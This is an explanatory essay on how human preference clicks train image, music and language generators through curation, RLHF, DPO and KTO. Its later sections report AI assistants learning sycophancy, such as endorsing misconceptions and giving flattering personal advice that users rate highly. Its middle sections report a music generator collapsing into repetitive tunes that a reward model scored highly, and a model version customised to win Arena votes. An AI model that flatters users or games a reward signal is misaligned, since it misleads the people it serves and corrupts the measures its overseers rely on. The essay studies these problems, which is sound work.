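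After giving feedback on four app screens, participants compared the adapted system's output with the original system's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the adapted output in 61.5% of the 239 comparisons that did not end in a tie, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.47 under the Bradley–Terry rule. Eight participants favoured the adapted system overall, three were evenly split, and one preferred the original.

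The 61.5% reflects the combined effect of picks, edits and example screens, which Lee and colleagues did not test separately. Participants made about 28 edits to each screen they chose, and the tool used those edits to rewrite its instructions to the generator. It also gave the generator the finished screens as examples.

Tested by itself, the reward model from the last round scored the participant's pick above a rejected variant 64.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On a fixed set of screens from several rounds, which removes differences in difficulty between rounds, the figure was 59.6%. A version that only averaged in the finished screens eventually did worse on the fixed set than one with no updates. The rejected variants evidently carried useful information, which a program loses if it keeps only the winners.

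### Midjourney's ranked pairs

Midjourney had released personalisation profiles by June 2024 (Dataconomy, 2024). A user picked their preferred image from each of about 200 pairs, and could then apply the resulting profile by adding a short code to any prompt. According to Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)*, a profile is meant to replace the community's defaults with the user's own taste. The feature also learned from images the user had liked elsewhere on the site. The company warned that profiles would change as people rated more pairs.

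Midjourney turned personalisation on by default in its V7 model and required users to set it up first. In *V7 Alpha*, Midjourney said the set-up would take about five minutes. According to The Decoder, it consisted of 200 randomised pairs of images, and the system did not consider the prompts behind them. At Midjourney's estimate, that leaves about a second and a half per pair. Midjourney's announcements give no figure for how well a profile predicts a user's later choices.

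The writer Gwern Branwen rated 5,445 pairs of images in about a week. He found that his profile helped counter Midjourney's usual look, with its many colours and single centred figures, but he noticed little improvement after perhaps 400 ratings. He attributed this to the choice of pairs. If a pair set a photograph of a swimsuit model against an abstract painting, a click on the painting could reflect its subject, its colours or a fault in the photograph. Many other choices were predictable, because he kept seeing swimsuit photographs long after he had made clear that he didn't want them. He pointed out that a choice equally likely to go either way carries 1 bit of information, while one that a model can predict with 95% certainty carries less than 0.29 bits. He guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons could do more than 1,500 of the existing kind.

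Branwen wanted pairs that were as similar as possible in everything except their aesthetics. This seems to conflict with the calculation in which pairs that differ in both features teach more, but that calculation assumes that the model measures everything the person responds to. If someone rejects a picture because of a malformed hand, and the model has no feature for hands, the click wrongly changes the weights for colour or style. Holding the subject and quality fixed prevents this error. Random pairs are also not chosen to separate the effects of features that earlier pairs varied together.

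Branwen was reporting one user's impression, and he ran no controlled test. Another user replied that most of the roughly 2,000 images they had ranked were ones they would never want to make, yet their profile somehow captured some of their key tastes. Branwen's summary, *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, calls the feature inefficient, noisy and crude but still recommends it. He advised rating pairs until the profile starts to work and then stopping. He also suspected that the ranking page might put Midjourney's own ranking tasks ahead of the user's profile. That would help explain the random pairs, since a company needs ratings of all sorts of pictures to learn its users' average taste.

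The rebuilt version, with its lower minimum of 40 ratings, came out at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support*. Midjourney said that users should no longer need 10,000 ratings in practice, which suggests that the earlier version did make poor use of them. For V8, Geeky Gadgets describes a grid of images that users select or deselect, so Midjourney may be phasing out the pairs.

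### Where nobody has clicked

A reward model can score any output, but the clicks only provide evidence about outputs like those people have compared. The cats in the worked example had a detail value of at most 1. The model would predict that the person prefers a bright cat with a detail value of 5 to the bright, detailed cat 97% of the time, even though the picture might be an unreadable tangle of whiskers and petals. No click supports this prediction, which rests entirely on the assumption that reward keeps rising with detail. A search for the highest score will tend to find pictures like this one.

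A program that tracks uncertainty would give this woodcut of a cat a score with a wide margin of error, and could show it to the person for a choice before relying on that score. But the margin also depends on the features. If no feature separates a woodcut from a blurred photograph, the two get the same score and margin, and clicks on blurred photographs will narrow the margin for woodcuts too.

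A reward model's accuracy on one collection of outputs may not carry over to another. When Lee and colleagues tested theirs on screenshots of existing apps, it generally became more accurate as they gave it more examples of an app's style. But when they tested it with live participants and newly generated screens, adding examples helped little or not at all. The automatic aesthetic score in Hall and Yaman's experiment was a similarly poor guide to the pictures bred with it.

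The overnight search for a woodcut cat has the same weakness. If the person has never been shown a woodcut, the reward model can rank one only by what it shares with the cats they chose, such as strong outlines or few colours. If those cats were mostly soft daylight photographs, the woodcut may rank near the bottom of the 30,000, and the person will never see it. The program can guard against this by reserving a few places on each screen for pictures with uncertain scores, but the person won't want most of them, and each takes the place of a more promising picture.

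## How do clicks change the generator itself?

A reward model that scores woodcuts too low hides them from one person, but if a developer trains the generator on the same clicks, woodcuts can become rarer for all its users. The simplest such training is curation, which needs only the pictures people picked and no reward model.

### One round of picking

In each round, the generator produces many sets of K variants, and people pick one from each set. The next version learns to imitate the picks. With enough picks and perfect training, it would produce each output exactly as often as people picked it.

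An output, x, can appear in any of the K places in a set, and it must then beat the other K − 1 variants. Therefore

new chance of x = old chance of x × K × (average chance that x wins its set).

Ferbach and colleagues combine the last two terms into a single selection factor. Under the Luce rule it is

selection factor of x = average of K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the other K − 1 variants),

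where the average runs over all the sets in which x might appear. The factor never exceeds K, and an output that wins exactly 1 time in K has a factor of 1 and stays as common as before.

Suppose 1% of the poppy-field cats are watercolours with a reward of 1, and the rest are photographs with a reward of 0. People see pairs, so K is 2. A watercolour usually appears beside a photograph and beats it 73% of the time. Occasionally it appears beside another watercolour and wins half the time. Its average chance of winning is therefore 72.9%. Multiplying this by K gives the factor, 1.46, so the share of watercolours rises from 1% to 1.46%.

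With very many variants, the calculation becomes simpler. The sum of e^r over the other variants is then almost the same for every set, about K times the average of e^r. K cancels, and the factor becomes

e^r(x) / (average of e^r).

Each further round multiplies by e^r again, and the average only rescales the result so that the chances add up to 1. If p0(x) is the original chance of x, then after t rounds

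p_t(x) = p0(x) × e^(t × r(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the chances add up to 1.

The table follows the watercolours' share through twelve rounds.

| After round | Pairs (K = 2) | Four variants (K = 4) | Very many variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 6% | 21% | 60% |
| 7 | 13% | 52% | 92% |
| 10 | 34% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 56% | 98% | 99.9% |

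Watercolours first make up more than half of the output in round 12 when people choose from pairs, in round 7 when they choose from sets of four, and in round 5 when they choose from very many variants. People choose equally carefully in all three cases. Larger sets speed up the shift because a single click can favour a rare watercolour over more photographs at once.

### The same result as RLHF

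RLHF reaches the same distribution by another route. In 2017, researchers had people compare short clips from simple video games, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained a program to score highly on it. Two years later, a team at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. After fitting a reward model to people's comparisons, developers adjust the generator's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

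average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original generator).

The KL weight, β, sets the price of moving away from the original. The best possible generator under this objective has a known formula:

best chance of x = p0(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z.

The objective is highest when the generator matches the distribution in the formula. For any generator, the objective equals β × ln Z minus β times the generator's KL divergence from that distribution. The first term is the same for all generators, so the objective is highest when the divergence is lowest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

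Curation with very many variants produces this same distribution after t rounds, with t in place of 1/β. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of curation are therefore equivalent to RLHF with a KL weight of 1/t. They find this surprising because a developer who trains on picked images never computes a reward or a penalty.

For the watercolours, five rounds of curation correspond to a KL weight of 0.2. At a share of 60%, the average reward is 0.60 and the KL divergence is 2.09 nats, so the objective is 0.60 − 0.2 × 2.09 = 0.18. If every picture were a watercolour, the average reward would be 1, but the divergence would be 4.61 nats and the objective only 0.08. Leaving the generator unchanged would give an objective of 0.01. RLHF with this weight therefore stops at 60%, the same share that five rounds of curation produce.

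A sixth round of curation would change the generator further, whereas more RLHF training with the same penalty would not. Developers using RLHF choose the penalty weight β beforehand, but curation has no such setting, and its effective penalty weight falls with each round, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. The effective penalty can also fall in RLHF if developers repeat the training and measure the KL divergence each time from the latest version instead of the first. Ten such updates with β = 1 and an unchanged reward are equivalent to one update with β = 0.1.

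The equivalence is exact only with very many variants. The selection factor can't exceed K, the number of variants, however high the reward, so Ferbach and colleagues describe small sets as a form of regularisation, a limit on how far training can move the generator. Twelve rounds of choosing from pairs take the watercolours about as far as RLHF with a weight of 0.21. When outputs have many different rewards, however, no single weight exactly reproduces the result of choosing from pairs.

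The two methods also get their rewards from different sources. In curation, people judge the current generator's outputs in every round, while RLHF uses a reward model in their place.

### Where repeated curation ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove that curation without any other data keeps raising the reward until only the best outputs remain. Their theorems concern the average of e^r rather than of r itself. In each round, this average rises by at least

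(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest e^r).

Variance measures how widely values are spread. Choosing among cats that are about equally good improves them little, while choosing from a mixture of good and bad cats improves them quickly. This is why, in the table's results for pairs, the share of watercolours rises by half a percentage point in the first round and by 11 points in the twelfth. The variance is greatest when the two kinds are equally common.

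As the best outputs take over, the average of e^r approaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. Outputs with a lower reward disappear, even if people liked them almost as much, and those with the highest reward remain in their original proportions. If people like daytime and night-time watercolours equally, and the original generator made twice as many daytime ones, the ratio stays at two to one.

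These results assume a generator that can learn any distribution perfectly and a reward that stays fixed. To test an actual generator, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round, the generator made 50,000 new images, a simulated chooser following the Luce rule kept 2,500 of them, and the researchers retrained the generator on those. The reward was five times the probability that an image classifier gave to "aeroplane", so an unmistakable aeroplane would beat an unmistakable cat more than 99% of the time.

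Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the output collapsed to aeroplanes. In a similar experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), aeroplanes also took a growing share of the output when the choices were honest. In both experiments, the researchers decided that aeroplanes were best. The results show that an actual network changes in the direction the theory predicts, but real people disagree with each other, and their preferences are seldom this strong.

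More recent studies relax some of the assumptions. Wei and colleagues' table of follow-up work includes one study that allows for users with different tastes and another in which several generators affect one another. In the second case, choices that would be harmless with a single generator can cause harm.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

The formula for the best generator is hard to use because Z is a sum over every output the generator could produce. RLHF instead works towards the best generator by trial and error. The generator produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts a penalty if the output has become more likely than it originally was. Training then makes higher-scoring outputs more common. Developers have to run several large models at once, and the process is often unstable. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds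 that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly affect the generator.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the reward model and the trial and error. Their method, DPO, uses the same formula backwards. If a generator is the best possible one for some reward, its chances reveal that reward:

r(x) = β × ln(new chance of x / original chance of x) + β × ln Z.

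Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when they are compared. The reward gap between them then depends only on how much more or less likely each one has become. Let L(x) stand for ln(new chance / original chance), and let σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry rule gives the chosen answer a chance of σ(reward gap), so the loss for one click is

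DPO loss = −ln σ(β × (L(chosen) − L(rejected))).

Training minimizes this loss across all the clicks, which should make the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the original generator. The calculation is the same as fitting a reward model to clicks, except that the generator itself serves as the reward model.

Suppose the original generator gives a detailed cat and a plain cat a 2% chance each, and the person picks the detailed one. Before training, both L values are 0, so the predicted chance of this click is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the detailed cat's chance to 3% and lowers the plain cat's to 1%, then with β = 0.5 the predicted chance of the click is 63% and the loss falls to 0.46.

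Clicks that the generator already predicts well change its weights very little, as in fitting a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of DPO, which did not reduce the effect of these clicks, could make a language model's output degenerate. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising texts and answering in dialogue.

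The loss still includes the KL penalty, though not as a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty enters through the comparison with the original generator. But the loss depends only on the ratio of the two pictures' probabilities. If the detailed cat fell from 2% to 1% and the plain one from 2% to a third of a per cent, the loss would be 0.46 again. The probability they lost would go to other pictures, which nobody compared in that click.

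### Training on single thumbs

A thumbs-up comes without a rejected response to compare it with, so DPO can't use it directly. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that can, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in whose theory of choice people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against a reference point.

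KTO's reference point is the KL divergence between the new and original generators, written z here. Since this is the average of L over the new generator's outputs, an output is above the reference point if its chance has risen more than is typical. The method assigns a value to each judged output:

value of a thumbs-up = w × σ(β × (L(x) − z))

value of a thumbs-down = w × σ(β × (z − L(x)))

KTO loss = average of (w − value).

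In KTO, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and w is the weight of the click. Developers can weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down separately, so if a chat assistant receives ten times as many of one as of the other, they can compensate by giving the rarer kind more weight.

Suppose an answer has become twice as likely as it originally was, so L is 0.69. The reference point is 0.2, and β and w are both 1. The loss is 0.38 if the person gave a thumbs-up and 0.62 if they gave a thumbs-down. Training therefore pushes the probability of liked answers to rise more than average and that of disliked answers to rise less.

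KTO also responds less than DPO to very surprising clicks. DPO adjusts the weights most when the generator's prediction is badly wrong. In KTO, the curve σ flattens at both ends, so a thumbs-up for an answer that training has made very unlikely has little effect. This limits the damage from accidental clicks, but it could also make KTO slow to learn a real but unusual preference.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair in existing data into one liked and one disliked answer, then compared KTO with DPO. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, and could match it with up to 90% fewer liked examples. In an earlier experiment, they gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, and trained with a form of RLHF's usual algorithm. This did as well as DPO for every model except the largest. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing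 which answers were good, not how good they were. However, for models with up to 7 billion weights, preference training gave almost no improvement over ordinary training on good examples, so tests on those models could hardly have shown a difference between the methods.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends KTO to image generators. Midjourney's like and dislike buttons would provide the kind of data this method needs.

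### What each method keeps

Breeding, curation, RLHF and DPO can all begin with the same click, but they keep different information from it.

| Method | What is stored | What changes | What holds the generator back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | The chosen outputs' recipes | The next variants on the screen | Its weights stay fixed |
| Curation | The chosen outputs | The weights, which learn to imitate the picks | A factor of at most K per round, and any reference data in the mix |
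| RLHF | The comparisons, a reward model and a copy of the original generator | The weights, which learn from the reward model's scores | The KL penalty |
| DPO | The comparisons and a copy of the original generator | The weights, which learn from the comparisons directly | The original generator's chances and β |

Curation discards the rejected pictures, so the generator can learn what to avoid only by seeing less of it. If no kept picture shows a malformed hand, the generator will produce fewer malformed hands. DPO, by contrast, directly trains the generator to make the rejected picture less likely relative to the chosen one.

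DPO and KTO were still in use after 2024. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on KTO to make reasoning models more accurate about facts. In their basic forms, DPO and KTO learn from a fixed collection of judgements. Because the generator changes during training, the later stages rely on judgements of outputs that it may no longer produce.

*Online* training avoids this by collecting new judgements in every round. The current generator produces variants, a person or a reward model judges them, and the program updates the weights before the next round. Standard RLHF is partly online, because the reward model scores new outputs throughout training. But the reward model itself is based on earlier clicks unless the developers keep collecting new ones. DPO can also run online if developers collect new pairs from each updated generator, though this requires more judging. Having a person judge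 every round is the slowest approach and the most similar to clicking on a grid of cats.

### A click credits everything in the picture

The formulas give each output its own reward and its own chance, but training can't adjust one picture without affecting others. A click applies to a whole output, rather than to one of its features. When the person in the earlier example picked a dark, detailed cat over a bright, plain one, the reward model learned to score both darkness and detail higher. A generator trained on that click would produce more of both. Further clicks can separate the two features, but if detailed cats are nearly always dark, people who choose detail will choose darkness almost as often, and even perfect training would make the pictures darker.

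Ferbach and colleagues produced this effect in a second CIFAR-10 experiment. This time the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top-scoring class, so the choice did not directly favour aeroplanes or any other class. Yet the shares of the ten classes became increasingly unequal over the rounds. The classifier tends to be more confident about some classes than others, so picking clear pictures also meant picking more pictures from those classes. When the researchers mixed real pictures back in, the shares stayed roughly equal.

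Clicks on pictures for one prompt can also change what a generator produces for other prompts, because the same weights serve many prompts. Suppose a simplified generator has a single weight for darkness that applies to every prompt, and training on clicks on cat pictures multiplies the odds of a dark picture by 1.65. If 10% of its pictures of "a beach at noon" were dark before, about 15% are dark afterwards, even though nobody judged a beach picture. In the formulas, each prompt has its own distribution, so the beach pictures would not have changed.

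A real network has millions or billions of weights and can learn that darkness suits some subjects better than others, but only if its training data reflect that difference. Developers rely on preferences spreading to pictures that nobody has compared, since people can judge only a tiny fraction of the outputs a generator might produce. A preference for well-drawn hands would be almost useless if it applied only to the pictures people compared. The same mechanism also spreads a preference for dark pictures of cats to pictures of beaches.

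A person who prefers one of two 300-word answers may be responding to a single sentence, but the click gives credit to every word in the answer. A LessWrong discussion, *on learning to summarize*, considers asking people to judge individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. A developer could then train on those judgements directly, without reinforcement learning. But a long answer contains hundreds of tokens, and readers can't judge many of them until they have seen what follows.

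### One person's clicks and one generator

Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern Branwen tried to train a music generator on his taste. As he describes in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he started with a small version of GPT-2 that he had trained on folk tunes. The tunes were in ABC notation, which represents notes as letters, so a language model can compose by writing text.

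Branwen listened to about ten seconds of each of two tunes and chose the better one. A program fitted a reward model to his choices and then used reinforcement learning to train the generator. He rated some of the new tunes, added them to the data and started again. The process took more than 40 hours, over about 23 iterations and 7,429 comparisons, counting each tie as two. He usually had to stop after about 200 ratings, or an hour, and he couldn't do anything else while rating because he would forget the first tune before the second had finished.

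At the end, he compared tunes from the trained and original generators without knowing which was which. He preferred the trained generator's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (his write-up gives 46%). If he had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in nine, so the test doesn't show that training made the music worse, though it does make a large improvement unlikely. The two generators used different sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training.

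Part of the trouble came from a rule in OpenAI's code, meant for English prose, that gave a reward of −1 to any passage without a full stop near the beginning. ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune received the same −1. Because the rewards were identical, the generator could not learn to prefer one tune to another. Branwen found the rule and removed it, but a developer who looked only at the clicks would never have noticed the problem.

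He also had the program judge some pairs automatically, rejecting a tune if it was unplayable or matched a list of known faults. These judgements brought the data to 25,508 comparisons, of which he had made less than a third himself. He later worried that the reward model had learned mostly to recognise broken notation and had learned little about which playable tunes he liked.

The training runs also kept collapsing. The generator would start repeating a single note or short phrase, and the reward model would score it highly. Branwen could mark such tunes as bad and retrain the reward model, but that took about a day, and the next run usually collapsed into another repetitive pattern. He points out that the training objective does not penalise a generator for producing the same high-scoring tune every time.

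The KL penalty should have limited this, but Branwen had lowered its starting weight from 0.15 to 0.02 because it seemed to stop the generator from trying anything new. That change is equivalent to going from about 7 rounds of curation to 50, although the code adjusted the weight during training. When he went back to a stronger penalty, the generator remained steady for longer and then collapsed abruptly.

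Branwen suspected that he had too few ratings, since some of OpenAI's text tasks had needed as many as 60,000. He also regretted comparing unrelated tunes, a fault he later found in Midjourney's pairs of images. OpenAI had compared different continuations of the same opening, so fewer differences could explain each choice. Branwen likens this to studying identical twins, who have so much in common that a researcher can detect an effect with far fewer people. He didn't rerun the project with shared openings or search systematically for better training settings, so he could not tell which change would have helped most.

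His ten-second excerpts added another source of error. He judged many tunes by their openings, reasonably assuming that a tune that starts badly rarely becomes excellent. But the reward model received up to 256 tokens of each tune, including notes he might not have heard, so a dull ending could be credited as good because he liked the opening.

Branwen estimated that subtle musical taste might take millions of ratings, far more than one person could provide, and suggested asking the public. Artbreeder, a website for breeding images, had produced about 56 million pictures in less than five months, or roughly 9 million clicks at six pictures per screen. A crowd like that could supply enough comparisons to train a generator, but the generator would learn what the crowd liked. Branwen's 7,429 choices would make up less than a thousandth of the data.

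## What does a click record, and what does it miss?

A click records which variant of a piece of music a person picked at one moment. It doesn't record how strongly they preferred it, why they picked it, or whether they would pick it again a week later. Even millions of clicks would improve a music generator only if each one measured what listeners care about.

A reward model estimates the size of a preference from how often people choose one variant over another. That frequency depends both on how much the difference between the variants matters and on how many people notice it. Suppose a chat assistant gives two similar answers about a medicine, and one of them states a dangerously high dose. One reader in ten knows the right dose and picks the correct answer, while the rest choose at random. The correct answer wins 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. In another pair,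 the answers differ only in layout. Everyone can see the difference, and 80% pick the tidier answer, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. A reward model fitted to these clicks gives a tidy layout about seven times as much reward as a correct dose, and collecting a million more clicks would only make both estimates more precise.

Researchers can recover some of the reasons that clicks don't record by checking what the winning outputs have in common. They have less evidence of how well an output works in use, because people usually click before they use it. Someone planning a trip may pick the livelier of two itineraries, then find the museum closed when they get there. This is *superficial approval*, a choice based on how an output looks when the person chooses it rather than how well it serves them.

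### What the preferred answers had in common

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied why crowd workers made 15,000 choices in a public dataset, each time picking the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. Each feature scored +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers fitted a weight to each, much as in the example of the bright and detailed cats.

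The 23 weights correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back from the fitting, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data. The strongest feature changed an answer's chance of winning by only about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the first. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

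The researchers tested that case with 266 common misconceptions, pairing a truthful answer that explained each mistake with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant also usually scored the truthful answer higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because a reward model had selected each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. But the crowd workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and a person who believes one may be more likely to prefer the endorsement.

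It is less certain whether such clicks make assistants sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was trained against its reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues re-examined the link between clicks and agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They separated agreement with sound claims, which is often helpful, from agreement with claims that need correction. An automatic grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement.

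In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions, but only 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

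The datasets differed most when the user made a false claim about morals or other people. On Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, it was the less agreeable one slightly more often. Perhaps people like agreement more when the mistaken belief is their own, but the datasets' questions and instructions also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison.

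Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But they add that clicks rewarding agreement with sound claims may teach a generator to agree in general. Inappropriate agreement also has sources other than clicks. When the researchers placed a matching user profile before the question, it rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any new training.

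### A confident tone

Even people who want accurate answers can only mark down the errors they notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group to check the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's rating the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

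In a second experiment, the researchers gave the language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers then looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported factual errors at these rates:

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
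| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported errors in cautious answers more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers only about one-eleventh as often. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five writing styles, so each of their percentages probably rests on 15 errors or fewer. Those numbers are too small to show that assertive answers contained more errors, but large enough to show that the crowd missed most of the errors in them. A person who clicks on a preferred answer is likely to miss even more, since nobody has asked them to check anything.

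Assertive answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness might raise the ratings, or good answers might simply sound more confident. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

### Votes on Arena

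Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, has the largest public record of such choices. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. By 21 August 2026, the site's main text ranking covered 394 models and was based on more than 7.9 million votes, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an article by the Iranian news agency Mehr News.

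Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry rule and the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. According to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking in mid-November 2026 with 1,526 points, and the tenth model had 1,497. The leader would win only about 54% of votes against the tenth, so anything that sways a few voters in a hundred can change the order.

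Length is one such influence. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. The site's operators introduced *style control*, a correction that adds the style of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry rule:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + style weight × (style of A − style of B).

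Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B. Its odds of winning are 60/40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that, the remaining 0.16 means that A would win 54% of votes if the two models' answers were equally long. The calculation can separate the effect of length from A's other advantages because a model's answers vary in length from one question to the next.

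Style control changed the ranking. Arena found that length had the largest effect, and formatting such as headings and lists had a much smaller one. But longer answers may also win because they contain more of what the user needed, so the correction may remove some quality along with the style. Arena later added a correction for how positive an answer sounds, but warns that this analysis is observational and that tone may be correlated with quality. Corrections like these can only deal with influences that someone has thought to measure. A rival voting site also corrects for loading time, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

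Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena and released a different version to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena's operators saying that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was customised for human preference. The Decoder reported in *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* that the public version ranked significantly lower. Voters may have had good reasons to like the experimental version, but people could learn little from its score about the model they could download.

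Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

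Arena replied that the two scores were within the normal margin of error and that any developer could test several versions. It estimated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. The Leaderboard Illusion reports larger gains from a simulation, but its text is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena also objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary.

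The margins of error in the November ranking support Arena's estimate. The leader's score had a margin of plus or minus 10 points after about 4,300 votes. With that much random variation, the best of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each would score about 14 points too high. Even so, 11 extra points would have moved the tenth model in November up to fourth place.

Luck is probably the smaller problem. If the 27 versions really differ, private testing finds the one voters like best. Arena's operators consider this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models, but the voters' favorite is the best version only if votes measure what users need. Willison objected that private testing with unpublished scores encourages developers to game the ranking. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, developers may still test several versions, but a private-testing score stays preliminary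 until enough new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues also trained models with different shares of Arena data. As the share increased from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators point out that an AI judge decided those wins, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

By 2026, Arena had become a business that helps shape the models it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced a valuation of $1.7 billion in January and said that OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models for user preferences. According to Mehr News, Arena also began measuring factual accuracy that year by checking the claims in answers separately from the votes.

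### Liking advice and benefiting from it

Unlike the traveller who finds the museum closed, people who receive flattering advice may never discover that it was bad. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people either read about a personal conflict along with an AI model's advice or discussed one with a model. Those who received sycophantic advice were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. In two of the studies, they also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

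The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The researchers suggest that this may narrow users' attention to their own side, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so this is only a possible explanation. The experiments measured willingness to repair a conflict, not whether anyone later apologised. In some quarrels, the user may be right not to apologise.

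Asking for more detailed ratings wouldn't solve this problem, because people sincerely judged the flattering answers to be better. They may not notice the flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which people who used sycophantic models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, yet rated those models as less biased.

### Many tastes, one reward model

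Developers usually pool clicks from many people, which also loses information about how their preferences differ. A reward model fitted to everyone's clicks has to give each output a single reward, even if users disagree about it, as people often did about the phone screens.

Suppose a chat assistant can answer at three lengths, and 55% of its users like short answers best, then medium, then long. The other 45% like medium answers best, then long, then short. Everyone always clicks the answer they prefer, and each pair of lengths appears equally often. Short answers therefore beat each of the other lengths 55% of the time, while medium answers always beat long ones.

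Fitting the Bradley–Terry rule to these clicks gives rewards of about 1.0 for short answers, 1.5 for medium and 0 for long. The reward model therefore predicts that medium answers beat short ones 63% of the time, although most users prefer short ones. Medium answers get a high reward because everyone prefers them to long ones. If the long answers had never appeared, short answers would have had the higher reward.

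A medium answer may be a fair compromise, since it is nobody's least favorite. But the developer never chose to compromise. The reward model treats all the clicks as coming from one person who keeps changing their mind, so the developer can't tell from it that there are two groups of users, each certain of what they prefer.

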